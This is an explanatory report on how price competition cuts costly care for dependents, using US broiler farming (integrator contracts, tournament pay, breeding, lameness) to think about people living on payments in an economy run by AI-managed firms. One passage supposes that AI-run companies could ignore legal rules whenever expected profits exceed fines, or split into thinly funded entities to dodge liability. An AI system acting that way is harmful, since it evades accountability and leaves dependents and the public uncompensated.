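# How competition between firms affects care for dependent populations, from factory farming to economies run by AI

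## The question, and why farm animals are the comparison

Firms that compete on price have a reason to cut any cost their rivals avoid. Some of this spending pays for the living conditions of people or animals who depend on a firm but do not buy from it, such as the floor space of a chicken or the number of nurses on the night shift in a care home. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently raised the same problem on a larger scale. If AI systems came to run most firms and do most of the work, most people would live on whatever those firms, their owners or governments passed on to them. Would competition between the firms shrink that amount?

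### A concrete case

In a hypothetical region of a million people, several hundred companies grow the food, move the freight and generate the power, and AI systems manage nearly all of these companies. Few residents have jobs, so most live on a monthly payment that the government funds by taxing the companies. Some also own shares that pay dividends. A contractor runs clinics and housing for the old and the sick at a fixed fee per resident.

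Every year, several people's decisions determine how much reaches these people. Legislators set the tax, knowing that a company can move its computers to a region with a lower one. Managers choose between paying a dividend and buying more equipment, while a rival that pays no dividend buys more equipment. The contractor decides how many nurses a clinic needs, and next year another bidder may offer to do the job with fewer. Even if nobody dislikes the residents, each generous decision may cost the firm money and bring nothing back, so that after enough rounds the generous firms are small or gone. But an economy that productive might be able to support a million people at almost no cost to its firms, and then no rival could gain much by refusing.

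The residents are a *dependent population*, a group whose living conditions depend on other people's spending decisions and which has little to offer or withhold in return. *Care* is spending of money, space, time or attention that improves dependents' lives. Some care pays for itself, as when vaccinating a flock means fewer birds die before slaughter. *Unpriced care* neither raises output nor earns a higher price, so its whole cost comes out of the firm's *margin*, which is what the firm keeps from each unit sold after costs. *Slack* is whatever a firm can spend on aims other than survival and still stay in business.

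*Competition* here means rivalry for the same buyers or investors, in which a firm with higher costs loses sales or capital and may eventually close. An *AI-run firm* is a business whose operating decisions are made by AI systems, whoever owns it. The definition applies whether or not those systems pursue their owners' goals, because even a perfectly obedient AI manager of a clinic business has to compete with bidders that employ fewer nurses.

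### AI-run firms and the law in late 2026

Very few businesses meet that definition yet. In some tiny companies, AI agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as email and payment cards, do much of the office work. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) described entrepreneurs who use teams of agents instead of employees, for work from answering sales emails to monitoring finances. A human founder is still in charge. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the safety company Andon Labs has gone further and put AI managers in charge of a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café. The lab is still the legal employer of the shop's staff, and when the AI manager recommended dismissing a worker, humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

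Human beings and the companies they own are legally responsible for such businesses. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

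Delaware may loosen its own arrangement through a draft bill that would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent managing its daily affairs. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the design in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Both advocate for it. Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An AIC could hold property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would not be liable for the company's debts except after underfunding it, or using it for fraud or a willful violation of law. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) lists one more exception, for activities that the member knew or should have known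 were outside the company's stated purpose.

The trial would run for 30 months and exclude banking. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature as of November 19, but Markovic reports that it has cleared a subcommittee. In June, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation.

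The June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would require an applicant to describe the risks to the public and to people who do not trade with the company. But approval would depend on whether the applicant understands the project and has a plan to protect *counterparties*, those who do business with the company, if the trial fails. The test does not require a plan to protect people who depend on an AIC without trading with it. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply, and so would claims for civil damages. Applicants could ask for exemptions from other laws and licensing rules, which the agency in charge of each rule could refuse.

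Critics doubt that ordinary penalties would restrain such a company, which Hoel and Aguirre call a machine corporation in *The Rights Monster* (2026). A court can fine or dissolve one but has nobody to imprison, so the company can ignore a legal standard of care, or any other rule, whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. The contrast with human-run firms may be smaller than it sounds, since prison is already an uncommon penalty for breaking care-home or animal-welfare rules. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a more practical problem in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many, each with too little money to pay for the harm it does.

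Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run, and expect its AI managers to take precautions because paying damages would reduce the money and computing power they need for their own goals. If that is right, liability would restrain AI-run firms much as it restrains others, but it would protect only those who can bring a claim.

Bans on AI personhood do not rule out machine corporations, which would be ordinary companies with software in charge. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bans, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would address machine corporations more directly by barring AI systems from serving as company officers or directors.

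### Customers, workers and dependents

How competition affects people depends on their relationship to the firm. Customers generally benefit, because a shopper who dislikes one supermarket's prices can go to another, which gives both supermarkets a reason to keep prices low.

Competition between firms can help or hurt workers. Several employers bidding for the same butchers will push up butchers' pay. But those employers may also sell to buyers who care only about price, which gives each of them a reason to hold wages down and speed up the line. In a county with one slaughterhouse, butchers have no other slaughterhouse nearby to work for. Workers do at least have *leverage*, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm its interests, because they can quit or strike.

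This report is about dependents such as farm animals and some people in care. A hen in an egg supplier's barn buys nothing and cannot leave. Keeping her costs money, and competition gives each egg company a reason to reduce that cost. A care home resident with dementia can be in a similar position. When the state pays the fees, the state is the customer, and the resident may be unable to complain or move.

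But one person can be all three at once, which complicates the picture of an AI-run economy. A pensioner is a customer to the grocer, and competition between grocers lets the pension buy more. To the taxpayers who fund the pension, the pensioner is a cost. In the imagined region, people who received money would still be customers of the AI-run firms, and probably well served, but they would depend on others to decide how much they received. People who received housing and clinics from a contractor would be more dependent, since they would choose neither the amount nor the supplier. Most adults today avoid this position by working, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies have served people partly because they depended on their work.

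### What chickens and pigs can show

Chicken and pig farming offers a long record of how dependents fare under price competition. One company's chicken breast looks much like another's, so buyers compare prices, and a producer with higher costs struggles to pass them on. The animals rely on the producer for feed, water, air and light. The record is also unusually good because producers weigh the feed and the animals, count the deaths and measure the floor space for their own accounts, and governments and universities have gathered such figures for decades. Countries passed welfare laws at different times, and some companies made welfare promises that others did not, so researchers can compare cases where a law or promise limited the effects of competition on the animals with cases where nothing did.

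Lewis Bollard, writing as program officer for farm animal welfare at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says the meat industry quickly adopted technology that raised efficiency, from antibiotics to mechanized slaughter, but largely shunned technology that mainly benefited the animals. His examples of the latter are immunocastration, a vaccine that replaces surgical castration in pigs, and in-ovo sexing, which identifies male chicks in the egg so that hatcheries don't have to kill them after they hatch. He sees AI tools following the same path. For every application that improves welfare, such as software that listens for chickens' distress calls, many more raise output.

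Bollard is an advocate who picked examples to make a point, in a newsletter rather than a study. The pattern still fits the distinction between care that pays for itself and care that does not, which farm records can test. Those records cannot so easily show that competition was the cause. Drugs improved, feed became cheaper and demand for meat rose in the same decades, and the Soviet Union built big indoor poultry complexes without competing poultry companies. Useful evidence needs to separate the effects of price pressure from those of everything else that changed.

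### Where people differ from livestock

A farm animal is its owner's property, and in meat production it is also the product, which both protects and harms it. The owner wants a broiler (a chicken raised for meat) alive and growing until it reaches slaughter weight, so the bird gets feed, water and some protection from disease. A company gains nothing similar from the survival of a stranger who lives on a government payment, so in that respect displaced people could be worse off than broilers. But broilers are also killed at six weeks and bred to grow faster than their legs can bear, and nobody would profit from treating displaced people that way.

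Firms also decide how many animals are born. When chicken gets cheaper and people eat more of it, companies hatch more chickens, so care per bird can fall while the number of birds rises. Companies don't set the human birth rate, so the number of people an AI-run economy would have to support is more or less given. If output grew much faster than those people's needs, their upkeep would take a smaller and smaller share of it and might become a negligible expense. The upkeep of chickens never becomes negligible to the chicken industry, because the flock grows with the industry. This difference is probably the best reason to think the comparison is too gloomy.

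People also have leverage through legal rights that farm animals lack. Animals cannot vote, own anything, sue or describe their conditions, so they depend on people who choose to speak for them. Hoel and Aguirre list the powers humans have, such as voting and holding property, and their protections, such as those against torture and arbitrary imprisonment. People who own shares in AI-run firms are entitled to part of the profit, regardless of how much their work is valued. But an AIC would hold some of these rights too. It could own property and go to court, perhaps against the people who depend on it, and with more money for lawyers than they have.

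Working horses may be a closer parallel than livestock. Owners kept them to pull plows and carts. Once engines did this more cheaply, owners stopped breeding replacements and sent many of the remaining horses to slaughter. This happened because owners no longer needed the horses' work, not because price competition forced them to spend less on feed.

Paupers on parish relief in England also brought little income to the people who supported them, but the law required local property owners to pay a tax for their relief. The owners argued for centuries about how little relief was enough. A Victorian man who took relief could lose his vote in parliamentary elections, so the people with the most at stake had no say in the amount.

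Who pays for displaced people, and what the payer gets in return, would determine which of these fates theirs most resembles. A company paid per head gains by taking in more people and spending less on each, as livestock companies do with animals. Owners who get nothing from their dependents and are free to stop paying are in the same position as the horses' owners were. Taxpayers with a legal duty to pay will do so, but they will fight over the rate. The imagined region already has the contractor and the tax. Whether it also has owners who can stop paying depends on how firmly its people hold on to their shares and votes.

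## How price competition removes care that no buyer pays for

The simplest case is a firm that has to pay for care out of its own sales. Suppose several firms sell chicken by the crate. Each spends 96 a crate on production and another 4 on care for the birds, and sells the crate for 102, which leaves a margin of 2. The care is extra floor space, which doesn't improve the birds' growth and which a shopper can't detect by looking at a chicken breast.

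### One firm drops the cost

One firm crowds its birds and saves 4 a crate. At the old price of 102, it would now earn 6 a crate. If cutting the price to 99 more than doubles its sales, it earns more in total, even though it makes only 3 a crate.

A rival that keeps the extra space and charges 102 loses buyers, who can get what looks like the same chicken for 99. If it cuts its price to 99 to keep them, it loses 1 on every crate, because its costs are still 100. Unless somebody covers the losses, it has to crowd its birds too or close.

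Once every remaining firm has costs of 96, they keep undercutting one another until margins are roughly back where they started. With a margin of 2, the price is 98. Buyers pay 4 less than before, and firms spend 4 less on the birds' care and earn the same margin. Only the first firm to crowd its birds made extra money, and it did so only until the price fell.

By this point the lower standard is normal. Builders design new barns for crowded flocks, and lenders expect costs of 96. A manager who restored the old floor space would lose 2 on every crate.

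Price cuts speed this up, but it can happen without them. If all the firms held their price at 102, the one without care would earn three times as much per crate as the others. It could reinvest that profit to build barns faster than they could, so a growing share of the birds would live in its barns.

### Care that saves money, sells or is compulsory

But competition spreads care that pays for itself. Suppose that 2.5 of the 4 goes on vaccines and ventilation and 1.5 on space, and that a firm without vaccines and ventilation loses birds worth 3 for every crate it sells. A firm that drops all the care then has costs of 99, while a firm that drops only the spending on space has costs of 98.5. The firm with the lowest costs therefore keeps vaccines and ventilation, and any firm without them will have to add them.

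Some buyers may also pay for birds to have more space. Ordinary chicken sells for 98, and a firm that gives its birds more space must charge 102 to earn the usual margin of 2. If a tenth of buyers will pay that, about a tenth of the birds keep their space. Richard Bennett of the University of Reading says in Foodservice Footprint's *Willing to pay for higher welfare* that consumers will pay more if sellers make the link between price and welfare clear. But some British farmers fear that imports from farms with lower standards will undercut them.

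Buyers also have to know which firm provides the care. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) models a market where buyers can see only how ethical the industry is on average. Suppose extra space for the birds costs 4 per crate of chicken, and buyers would pay 5 more per crate if all chicken came from uncrowded birds. A single seller would spend 4 and get back 5. If only one of two equal sellers provides the space, the average rises half as far, so buyers pay 2.5 more per crate from either seller. The seller that provides the space spends 4 per crate and gets back 2.5, and with ten equal sellers it would get back only 0.5.

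In the model, collusion does not solve this problem, because buyers still cannot tell the colluding firms apart. Common ownership helps somewhat, since a firm with a stake in its rivals also receives part of what they gain from its care. But in the two-seller case, each firm would need a claim on more than 60 percent of the other's profit before the space was worth providing.

A law can require the care instead. A firm that breaks the law still saves 4 a crate, so the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed 4. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 40 a crate. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed 400, about four times the price of the crate. A company with few assets could not pay that, so the threat would not deter it much. Zucca saw this danger in letting owners split one business into many thinly funded AI entities. But where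 a fine works, it protects the caring firms as well as the birds, because every seller then has costs of 100 and the price can return to 102 without anyone losing customers to a cheaper rival.

### Cochrane's treadmill

In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar sequence for new farm technology, which economists now call the *treadmill*. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation* sets out the steps (AKST stands for agricultural knowledge, science and technology). Farmers who adopt a cheaper or more productive method early make a windfall, because the price has not yet fallen. As others copy them, total output rises and the price drops, so farmers who still use the old method earn less for the same work. Those who are too poor, old or ill to change, or whose farms are too small, eventually give up. The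 remaining farmers take over their resources and run larger farms.

Two features of farming keep the treadmill going. No single farm among the thousands growing a crop can influence its price, so each tries to produce as much as it can at the going rate. And people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so extra output pushes the price down sharply. Demand grows over time, but supply has generally grown faster, so farm prices have declined over the long run, as CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) describes.

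The standard example of a technology that spread quickly among farmers is hybrid corn in Iowa, which harmed no animals. But a cage that fits more hens into a building can spread the same way, and so can a vaccine that keeps the hens healthy. Adoption depends only on whether the method lowers the cost per egg. Weltagrarbericht adds that the treadmill encourages farmers to push social and environmental costs onto others. The harm to a crowded hen is one of these costs, since it never appears in the farm's accounts.

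Debertin (2001), in *Are American Farmers Better Off as a Result of Technology Gains?*, found that net farm income fell from nearly 42 percent of the value of US farm output in 1950 to 21 percent in 1998. Farms produced much more in 1998, but after inflation their output was worth about the same, $144 billion against $136 billion. The drop in the income share does not by itself show that farmers failed to keep the gains from better technology, because a farm that replaces its own labor with purchased machinery and chemicals pays more of its revenue to suppliers even if it is doing well.

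Debertin also compared productivity with prices. Between 1949 and 1994, farm productivity rose to about 2.6 times its starting level, while the prices farmers received, relative to the prices they paid, fell to about a third of theirs. Multiplying the two figures gives revenue per dollar of inputs, which fell by about 16 percent. The economist Luther Tweeten made a similar comparison starting from 1910–14. By 1999, productivity had nearly quadrupled and relative prices had fallen to 36 percent of their starting level, so revenue per dollar of inputs had risen by about 42 percent. Whether farmers gained therefore depends partly on the starting year. In both comparisons, falling prices took away most of what higher productivity would have earned them.

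Shoppers got much of the benefit, at least for chicken. Rapid productivity growth between 1960 and 1995 lowered its retail price after inflation, according to *Technology, Organization, and Financial Performance in U.S. Broiler Production* (MacDonald, 2014). Debertin is less sure about food in general. US food prices had barely moved relative to other prices since 1985, and he suspected that large processors might be keeping some of the savings, though he thought this hard to prove. Whether savings reach shoppers therefore depends on competition at every stage between the farm and the shop.

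The treadmill also limits how long a firm can use an efficiency advantage to pay for care. Suppose the caring chicken firm finds a way to cut its production costs from 96 to 92. It can then spend 4 on care, charge 98 like everyone else and still earn 2. Once the others copy the method, the price falls to 94, and the caring firm again loses 2 on every crate.

### McInerney's curve

Farms competing on price keep vaccinating animals but cut their floor space, because vaccines raise output by more than they cost and extra space does not. In *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity* (2002), the agricultural economist John McInerney illustrated this difference with a curve that plots an animal's welfare, as people perceive it, against its productivity. The curve starts at point A, with an animal in the wild. When people feed the animal, shelter it and treat its diseases, productivity and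 welfare rise together until welfare peaks at point B.

Beyond B, farmers can still get more out of the animal by confining it, controlling its diet and breeding it for growth, but each gain now harms the animal. The curve slopes down, gently at first and then steeply, and ends at point C, where the strain is so great that the animal can't survive and the farm fails.

McInerney places modern livestock farming between B and C, with organic farms near the top and indoor broilers near the bottom. In 2002 a typical broiler reached two kilograms in 40 days, down from 70 in the past, and a cow gave twice as much milk as in his grandfather's day. "Nobody planned it this way," he writes. The changes came from demand for more and better food, and from individual farmers looking for an advantage in a competitive market.

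McInerney offered the curve as a way of thinking about the problem and did not fit it to data. It also covers only the techniques known at a given time. A new technique that improved welfare without reducing output would move the whole curve outward, so animals could be better off and more productive than before, though farmers would still face a trade-off. He thinks such techniques will be much harder to find than the ones that raised output.

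Even as a sketch, the curve helps test a common defense of intensive farming, that only well-kept animals are profitable. The defense is partly right. *Economics and Animal Welfare* (2014), a set of lecture notes from the charity World Animal Protection, lists ways good treatment makes money. Healthy animals need fewer vet visits, gently handled cows let down more milk, and animals that aren't hit during loading arrive at the slaughterhouse without bruises that would spoil the meat. On the curve, the defense holds between A and B, and again close to C, where pushing the animals any harder would kill too many of them.

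The review *Animal welfare and efficient farming* cites research showing that financial returns rise as farmers put more broilers into the same space, even though more birds go lame and more suffer bruises and scratches. Lame birds lose money, but crowding can raise the barn's total profit even as it lowers the profit per bird. To take invented figures, 20,000 birds that earn 30 cents each make a profit of $6,000, while 25,000 birds that earn 26 cents each make $6,500.

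Profit therefore limits how badly a farm treats its animals, but only far down the curve. McInerney argues that if nobody valued welfare, it would make sense for everyone to operate as close to C as was prudent. The law sets a higher limit, at a point he labels D, by banning treatment that society regards as cruel. He thinks most people would choose a balance between B and D, and he predicted that this point would move up the curve as societies grew richer and learned more about farming.

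A modest move back up the curve should cost little, because near the bottom a small loss of output brings a large gain in welfare. McInerney later gave rough figures in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (2016). If better conditions raised a farm's costs by 10 percent, the shop price would rise by only about 2.5 percent, since the farm accounts for about a quarter of what shoppers pay. The figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, it seems odd that farmers resist so hard.

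The worked example suggests why they do. The care costs 4, which is twice the firm's margin but less than 4 percent of the farm price, and would be about 1 percent of a shop price four times as high. McInerney argues that consumers ultimately pay for higher standards, just as they received most of the savings from lower ones. That is plausible when every seller has to meet the standard. But a firm that raises its standards alone can't pass on the cost, because its customers can buy from someone else at 98, so it can go bankrupt over a cost that shoppers would hardly notice.

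### Whether less competition would help

Weaker competition would let a firm's owners afford care, but it would not make them want to provide it. A firm with no rivals might be able to charge 110 for a crate that costs 100 with care included. Its margin of 10 would be well above what it needs to survive. The owners could spend the surplus on even more space for the birds, on dividends or on the chief executive's salary. They could also drop the existing care and earn 14. American chicken companies have some market power, since most of the farmers who raise their birds have only a few companies nearby to work for, according to MacDonald.

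Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that the intensity of competition often doesn't affect how ethically firms behave. Imagine a poultry farmer who would give up $5 of profit per crate to see the birds kept properly. The care costs $4, so the farmer provides it. Tougher competition makes it more tempting to drop the care and cut the price, because more customers would switch. But it also shrinks the margin, so each new customer brings in less profit. The effects cancel out if firms can change their prices freely, the cost of care per crate does not depend on how many crates the firm sells, and the farmer's concern is proportional to sales.

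In symbols, the owner adds care up to the point where

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here *a* is the amount of care per unit, W′(a) is the good done by a little more of it, and α is how much weight the owner gives to that good. On the right, c′(a) is the cost of the extra care and φ′(a) is the discount buyers would demand for it, which is negative if they would pay more. Neither the number of rivals nor how readily buyers switch between them appears on either side. Baland and Ferroni change only the last term, dividing φ′(a) by the number of firms when buyers see just the industry average, so the number of rivals matters in that case.

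The result also fails when the caring firm can't pay its bills. The owner in the example would willingly sell at 96, losing 4 in money for something worth 5 to them, but the firm still has to pay its feed supplier. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when owners differ in how much they care and competition is intense, every firm ends up at the standard of the least ethical owner. A single profit-seeking entrant can cause this even in a market made up entirely of non-profits. Their proof assumes that buyers prefer the less ethical product, but the same pressure arises in the chicken example, where buyers don't see the difference and the less ethical product is cheaper to make. Care can still survive if someone other than the owner pays for it, such as workers who accept lower wages at a firm they approve of.

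In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, Ponthière and Stevens (2024) object that competition drives out highly ethical suppliers. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that this can happen, but they would rather protect ethical firms and non-profits from profit-seeking rivals than weaken competition policy. Much of the disagreement depends on how similar owners are in how much they care. Where anyone can enter a market, one indifferent owner with enough money to expand can drive out more ethical suppliers, so it seems unsafe to rely on all owners caring equally.

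Slack can also come from outside the market, through donations, endowments, government support or a family that accepts a low return. McInerney notes that farm subsidies made life easier for farmers who were slower to become efficient, though productivity kept rising. In each case, as with the monopolist, the dependents benefit only if whoever controls the money chooses to spend it on them.

### When competition reduces care and when it does not

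Price competition tends to remove a particular kind of care when all of these conditions hold:

- The care costs more than it earns through higher output or fewer losses.
- Too few buyers will pay the full cost, or they can't tell which firms provide it.
- No workers or investors make up the difference by accepting lower wages or returns.
- A firm that drops the care saves more than it expects to pay in penalties.
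- At least one firm is willing to drop it, and that firm can expand or others can copy it.
- The firms that still provide it have to live on what they earn from sales.

If any one of these conditions fails, at least some care can survive, though perhaps only in part of the market. For example, a price premium protects only the animals whose meat sells for more, and a donor protects only the animals at the firm they support.

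Competition can even increase care when the price is fixed, because firms that can't offer a lower price have to attract customers some other way. Dewatripont and Tirole find that tougher competition then raises ethical standards if buyers value them and lowers them if buyers prefer lower standards. In the imagined region, the clinics receive a fixed fee per resident. If residents could judge the nursing and move between several contractors, each contractor would have a reason to hire more nurses. But if an official chose the contractor and cared more about a bribe or a quick signature than about nursing, adding bidders would reduce the number of nurses.

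## Chickens: contracts, breeding and consolidation

American chicken farming closely resembles the market in the worked example. In 1950, 95 percent of broiler producers were independent farmers. By 2011, 97 percent of broilers came from farms under contract to an *integrator*, a company that owns the birds, the feed and the slaughter plants and pays farmers to raise the birds. Over the same period, chicken became much cheaper, and companies took over most decisions about a bird's life from farmers.

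### From spare roosters to integrators

Before the 1930s nearly every American farm kept a few hens for eggs, and people ate the old hens and surplus young roosters. According to *Vertical Coordination in the Pork and Broiler Industries*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, the government rationed red meat but not poultry during the Second World War, and broiler production nearly tripled between 1940 and 1945. Breeders then developed chickens purely for meat, and antibiotics controlled disease well enough for farmers to keep large flocks indoors.

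An independent grower bought chicks from a hatchery and feed from a dealer, then sold the birds to whichever slaughterhouse offered the most. As chicken houses got bigger, working independently took more capital, and chicken prices were falling and unpredictable. Many farmers, especially in the rural South, couldn't afford the investment or didn't want the risk.

Feed companies saw a chance to sell more feed. At first they supplied it on credit, and the farmer kept the profit or bore the loss. Later they guaranteed the farmer a price, and eventually they kept ownership of the birds and paid a flat fee for raising them. By 1955 independent farmers produced only 10 percent of broilers. (The 1950 figure counts producers rather than birds, so the real drop may have been less steep.)

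In 1958 feed companies responded to high chick prices by ordering more breeding hens. Overproduction followed, and live broiler prices fell 13 percent by the next year and another 14 percent by 1961. After heavy losses, the feed companies bought or built hatcheries and slaughter plants so they could match the number of chicks to the demand for meat. Independent farmers then had fewer places to sell their birds. In the 1970s many feed companies left the chicken business, and slaughter companies took over almost the whole supply chain.

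Chicken farmers who fell behind on Cochrane's treadmill could often stay in business, but as contractors raising somebody else's birds.

### Who owns the birds and who makes the decisions

The usual contract splits the business like this:

| | Integrator | Grower |
|---|---|---|
| Owns | Birds, feed mill, hatchery, slaughter plant | Land, chicken houses, equipment |
| Pays for | Chicks, feed, medicine, transport | Labor, fuel, electricity, repairs, loan interest |
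| Decides | Breed, feed recipe, number of chicks, slaughter date | Daily care, within the company's rules |
| Bears the risk of | Changes in feed and chicken prices, and most problems that hit all farms at once | Poor results in their own flock, higher energy bills, houses standing empty |

Feed is by far the integrator's largest expense. In 2011 a pound of live chicken was worth 44.8 cents, according to MacDonald. Of that, the integrator spent 29 cents on feed, 5 cents on chicks and 0.4 cents on veterinary services, and paid the grower 5.6 cents. A breed that needs 10 percent less feed would save the integrator 2.9 cents a pound, about half of what it pays the grower.

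The grower's main expense is the buildings. In 2011 a farm with four new chicken houses in rural Georgia cost about $924,000, not including land. Farms that had raised broilers for less than six years owed an average of 51 percent of the value of their assets. Chicken houses have few other uses, and live birds don't travel well, so growers depend on the companies nearby. About 22 percent of growers had only one integrator in their area, and another 30 percent had two. Almost half of those with two said they couldn't switch.

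Once a grower has built the houses, the integrator can offer worse terms, because the grower still has to repay the loan. Economists call this a *hold-up* problem. *The Broiler Industry* (Vukina and Zheng, 2015) cites research showing that growers in areas with a single integrator earned fees about 8 percent lower than growers in areas with four or more.

The arrangement also makes it hard for a grower to give the birds more room. Each bird had a little under 0.9 square feet in 2011, judging by MacDonald's figures for floor area and flock numbers. The integrator decides how many chicks to deliver and pays the grower by the pound. If it delivered 10 percent fewer, the average grower would lose about $16,500 a year in fees, unless the remaining birds grew heavier or the company raised its rate. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *FAQs for Poultry Grower Payments Systems and Capital Improvement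 Systems* lists changing the stocking density as one way a company might unfairly alter a grower's pay.

### How tournament pay works

Flat fees gave growers little reason to be careful with the company's feed, so integrators added bonuses for efficient growers. Most now use *tournament pay*, which is based on how each grower compares with others delivering birds in the same week.

MacDonald gives an example based on a real contract with the numbers changed. A grower delivers 334,391 pounds of live chicken. The chicks, feed and medicine cost the company 34.24 cents per pound delivered, while the average for all flocks that week was 33.64 cents. The company subtracts the difference, 0.60 cents, from the grower's base fee of 5.55 cents a pound, which reduces the base pay of $18,559 by $2,006. After an energy allowance of $669 is added, the grower receives $17,221.

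This grower's costs were less than 2 percent above average, but the penalty was 11 percent of base pay. The grower also pays operating and interest costs out of the fee. If those costs were average, the penalty would cut what remains for the family's work and investment by nearly a quarter.

When a contract passes on the full difference, as this one does, the deductions from some growers pay for the bonuses of others. If every grower learned to use 2 percent less feed, the average cost would fall too, so nobody's fee would rise. The integrator would get the saving, though competition might force it to pass that on to its customers.

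Tournament pay protects growers from some kinds of bad luck. A rise in feed prices or a regional heat wave affects every flock, so it leaves the comparison between growers roughly unchanged. But an average slaughter plant takes birds from only about a dozen growers a week, so one or two exceptional flocks can lower everyone else's pay.

The pay formula has mixed effects on the birds. A grower earns more by keeping the water running, the temperature right and the chicks alive. But a bird's pain affects the grower's pay only if it kills the bird or slows its growth. A lame chicken counts toward delivered weight if it reaches the plant. If the grower kills it in its sixth week, it has eaten six weeks of feed and adds no weight. Growers therefore have a financial reason to delay killing a suffering bird.

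Regulators have focused on fairness to growers. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service concluded that companies "lack compelling incentives" to run tournaments fairly, because an integrator that corrects unfair differences between growers bears the cost without benefiting directly. Chickens face the same problem when the price of their meat doesn't reflect how well they were cared for.

In January 2025 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule to stop integrators from docking growers' base pay (Clayton 2025, *USDA's Latest P&S Rule Now Final*). Companies could still pay bonuses, but regulators would presume a violation if pay based on comparisons between growers exceeded 25 percent of their total pay (PoultryMed 2025, *USA*). The rule was due to take effect in July 2026. The department has postponed it to the end of 2027, a delay that one large integrator and two trade associations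 supported and growers opposed (USDA Agricultural Marketing Service, *USDA Announces Delay of Effective Date of Grower Payment Systems Final Rule*). It may drop the rule altogether (Inklebarger 2026, *Watchdog group blasts USDA move to roll back poultry and livestock protections*).

### The Alberta experiment

Modern broilers grow faster partly because their feed and housing are better. To find out how much breeding alone had changed them, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised three strains side by side. The university had preserved two of them without breeding for faster growth, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. The third was the Ross 308, a commercial broiler from 2005. The team placed 180 chicks of each strain in four pens and fed them all the same modern diet for 56 days.

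| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kilogram gained, first 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg |

The 2005 birds weighed more than four and a half times as much as the 1957 birds. The last column shows the *feed conversion ratio*, the weight of feed eaten per unit of weight gained, which fell by 42 percent between the 1957 and 2005 strains. Part of that drop came from feed that the 1957 birds scattered but that was counted as eaten. Between 1978 and 2005 the ratio fell by only 12 percent, while the birds' weight more than doubled.

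Breeders also changed the bird's shape. Between 1957 and 2005, the main breast muscle's share of the body grew by 79 percent in males and 85 percent in females. The 2005 birds stood with their legs wider apart and their heads drawn back, probably to balance the extra weight in front.

The diet followed recommendations for the Ross 308, which may have favored the modern birds, but the experiment is still strong evidence that genes explain most of the difference in growth. Researchers comparing old and modern strains had earlier estimated the genetic share at 85 to 90 percent. The experiment is less informative about welfare, because the team did not score lameness and the pens were roomy, with about a third as many birds per square meter at the start as a typical American chicken house. Zuidhof and colleagues noted, however, that other researchers had linked selection for growth to skeletal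 defects, metabolic disorders and changes in immunity.

Integrators choose which of these birds to raise, and some have bought into breeding themselves. In the 1980s the breeding company Cobb introduced a bird that yielded 2 percent more boneless breast meat. This meat is sold by the million tons, so even a small gain mattered to Tyson Foods, the largest American integrator, which sold a lot of it. Tyson bought half of Cobb to keep competitors from monopolizing the breed, and the rest in 1994, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

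### How the birds fared

A smaller share of broilers die before slaughter than a century ago. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade group, puts losses at 18 percent in 1925, 7 percent in 1955 and 3.8 percent in 2011. But broilers are also slaughtered younger, at 112 days in 1925, 70 in 1955 and 47 in 2011. Per thousand birds, about 1.6 died each day in 1925, 1.0 in 1955 and 0.8 in 2011, so most of the fall in the daily death rate came before integrators took over. Since 2011 losses have risen to around 5 percent or more, which returns the daily rate to roughly its 1955 level.

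Better buildings probably helped keep deaths down. Between 2006 and 2011, the share of US chicken houses with evaporative cooling rose from 75 to 86 percent, and the share with tunnel ventilation, which pulls air through the house with large fans, rose from 76 to 90 percent. Both systems keep birds from overheating, and they pay for themselves because overheated birds stop growing or die.

Lameness is harder to see in a company's accounts. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues published a survey that scored how well 51,000 birds in 176 British flocks walked. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 percent walked poorly and 3.3 percent could barely walk, even though farms were already culling the worst cases. The risk varied by breed and rose with age, crowding and shorter periods of darkness. The team concluded that the main risk factors were tied to fast growth. A Norwegian survey by Erik Granquist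 and colleagues in 2019 still found moderate or severe lameness in about a quarter of birds.

An experiment from 2000 suggests that many lame broilers are in pain. Lame birds chose more of a feed containing a painkiller than sound birds did, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they ate. Walking badly doesn't by itself show that a bird is in pain, since a heavy breast also changes its gait.

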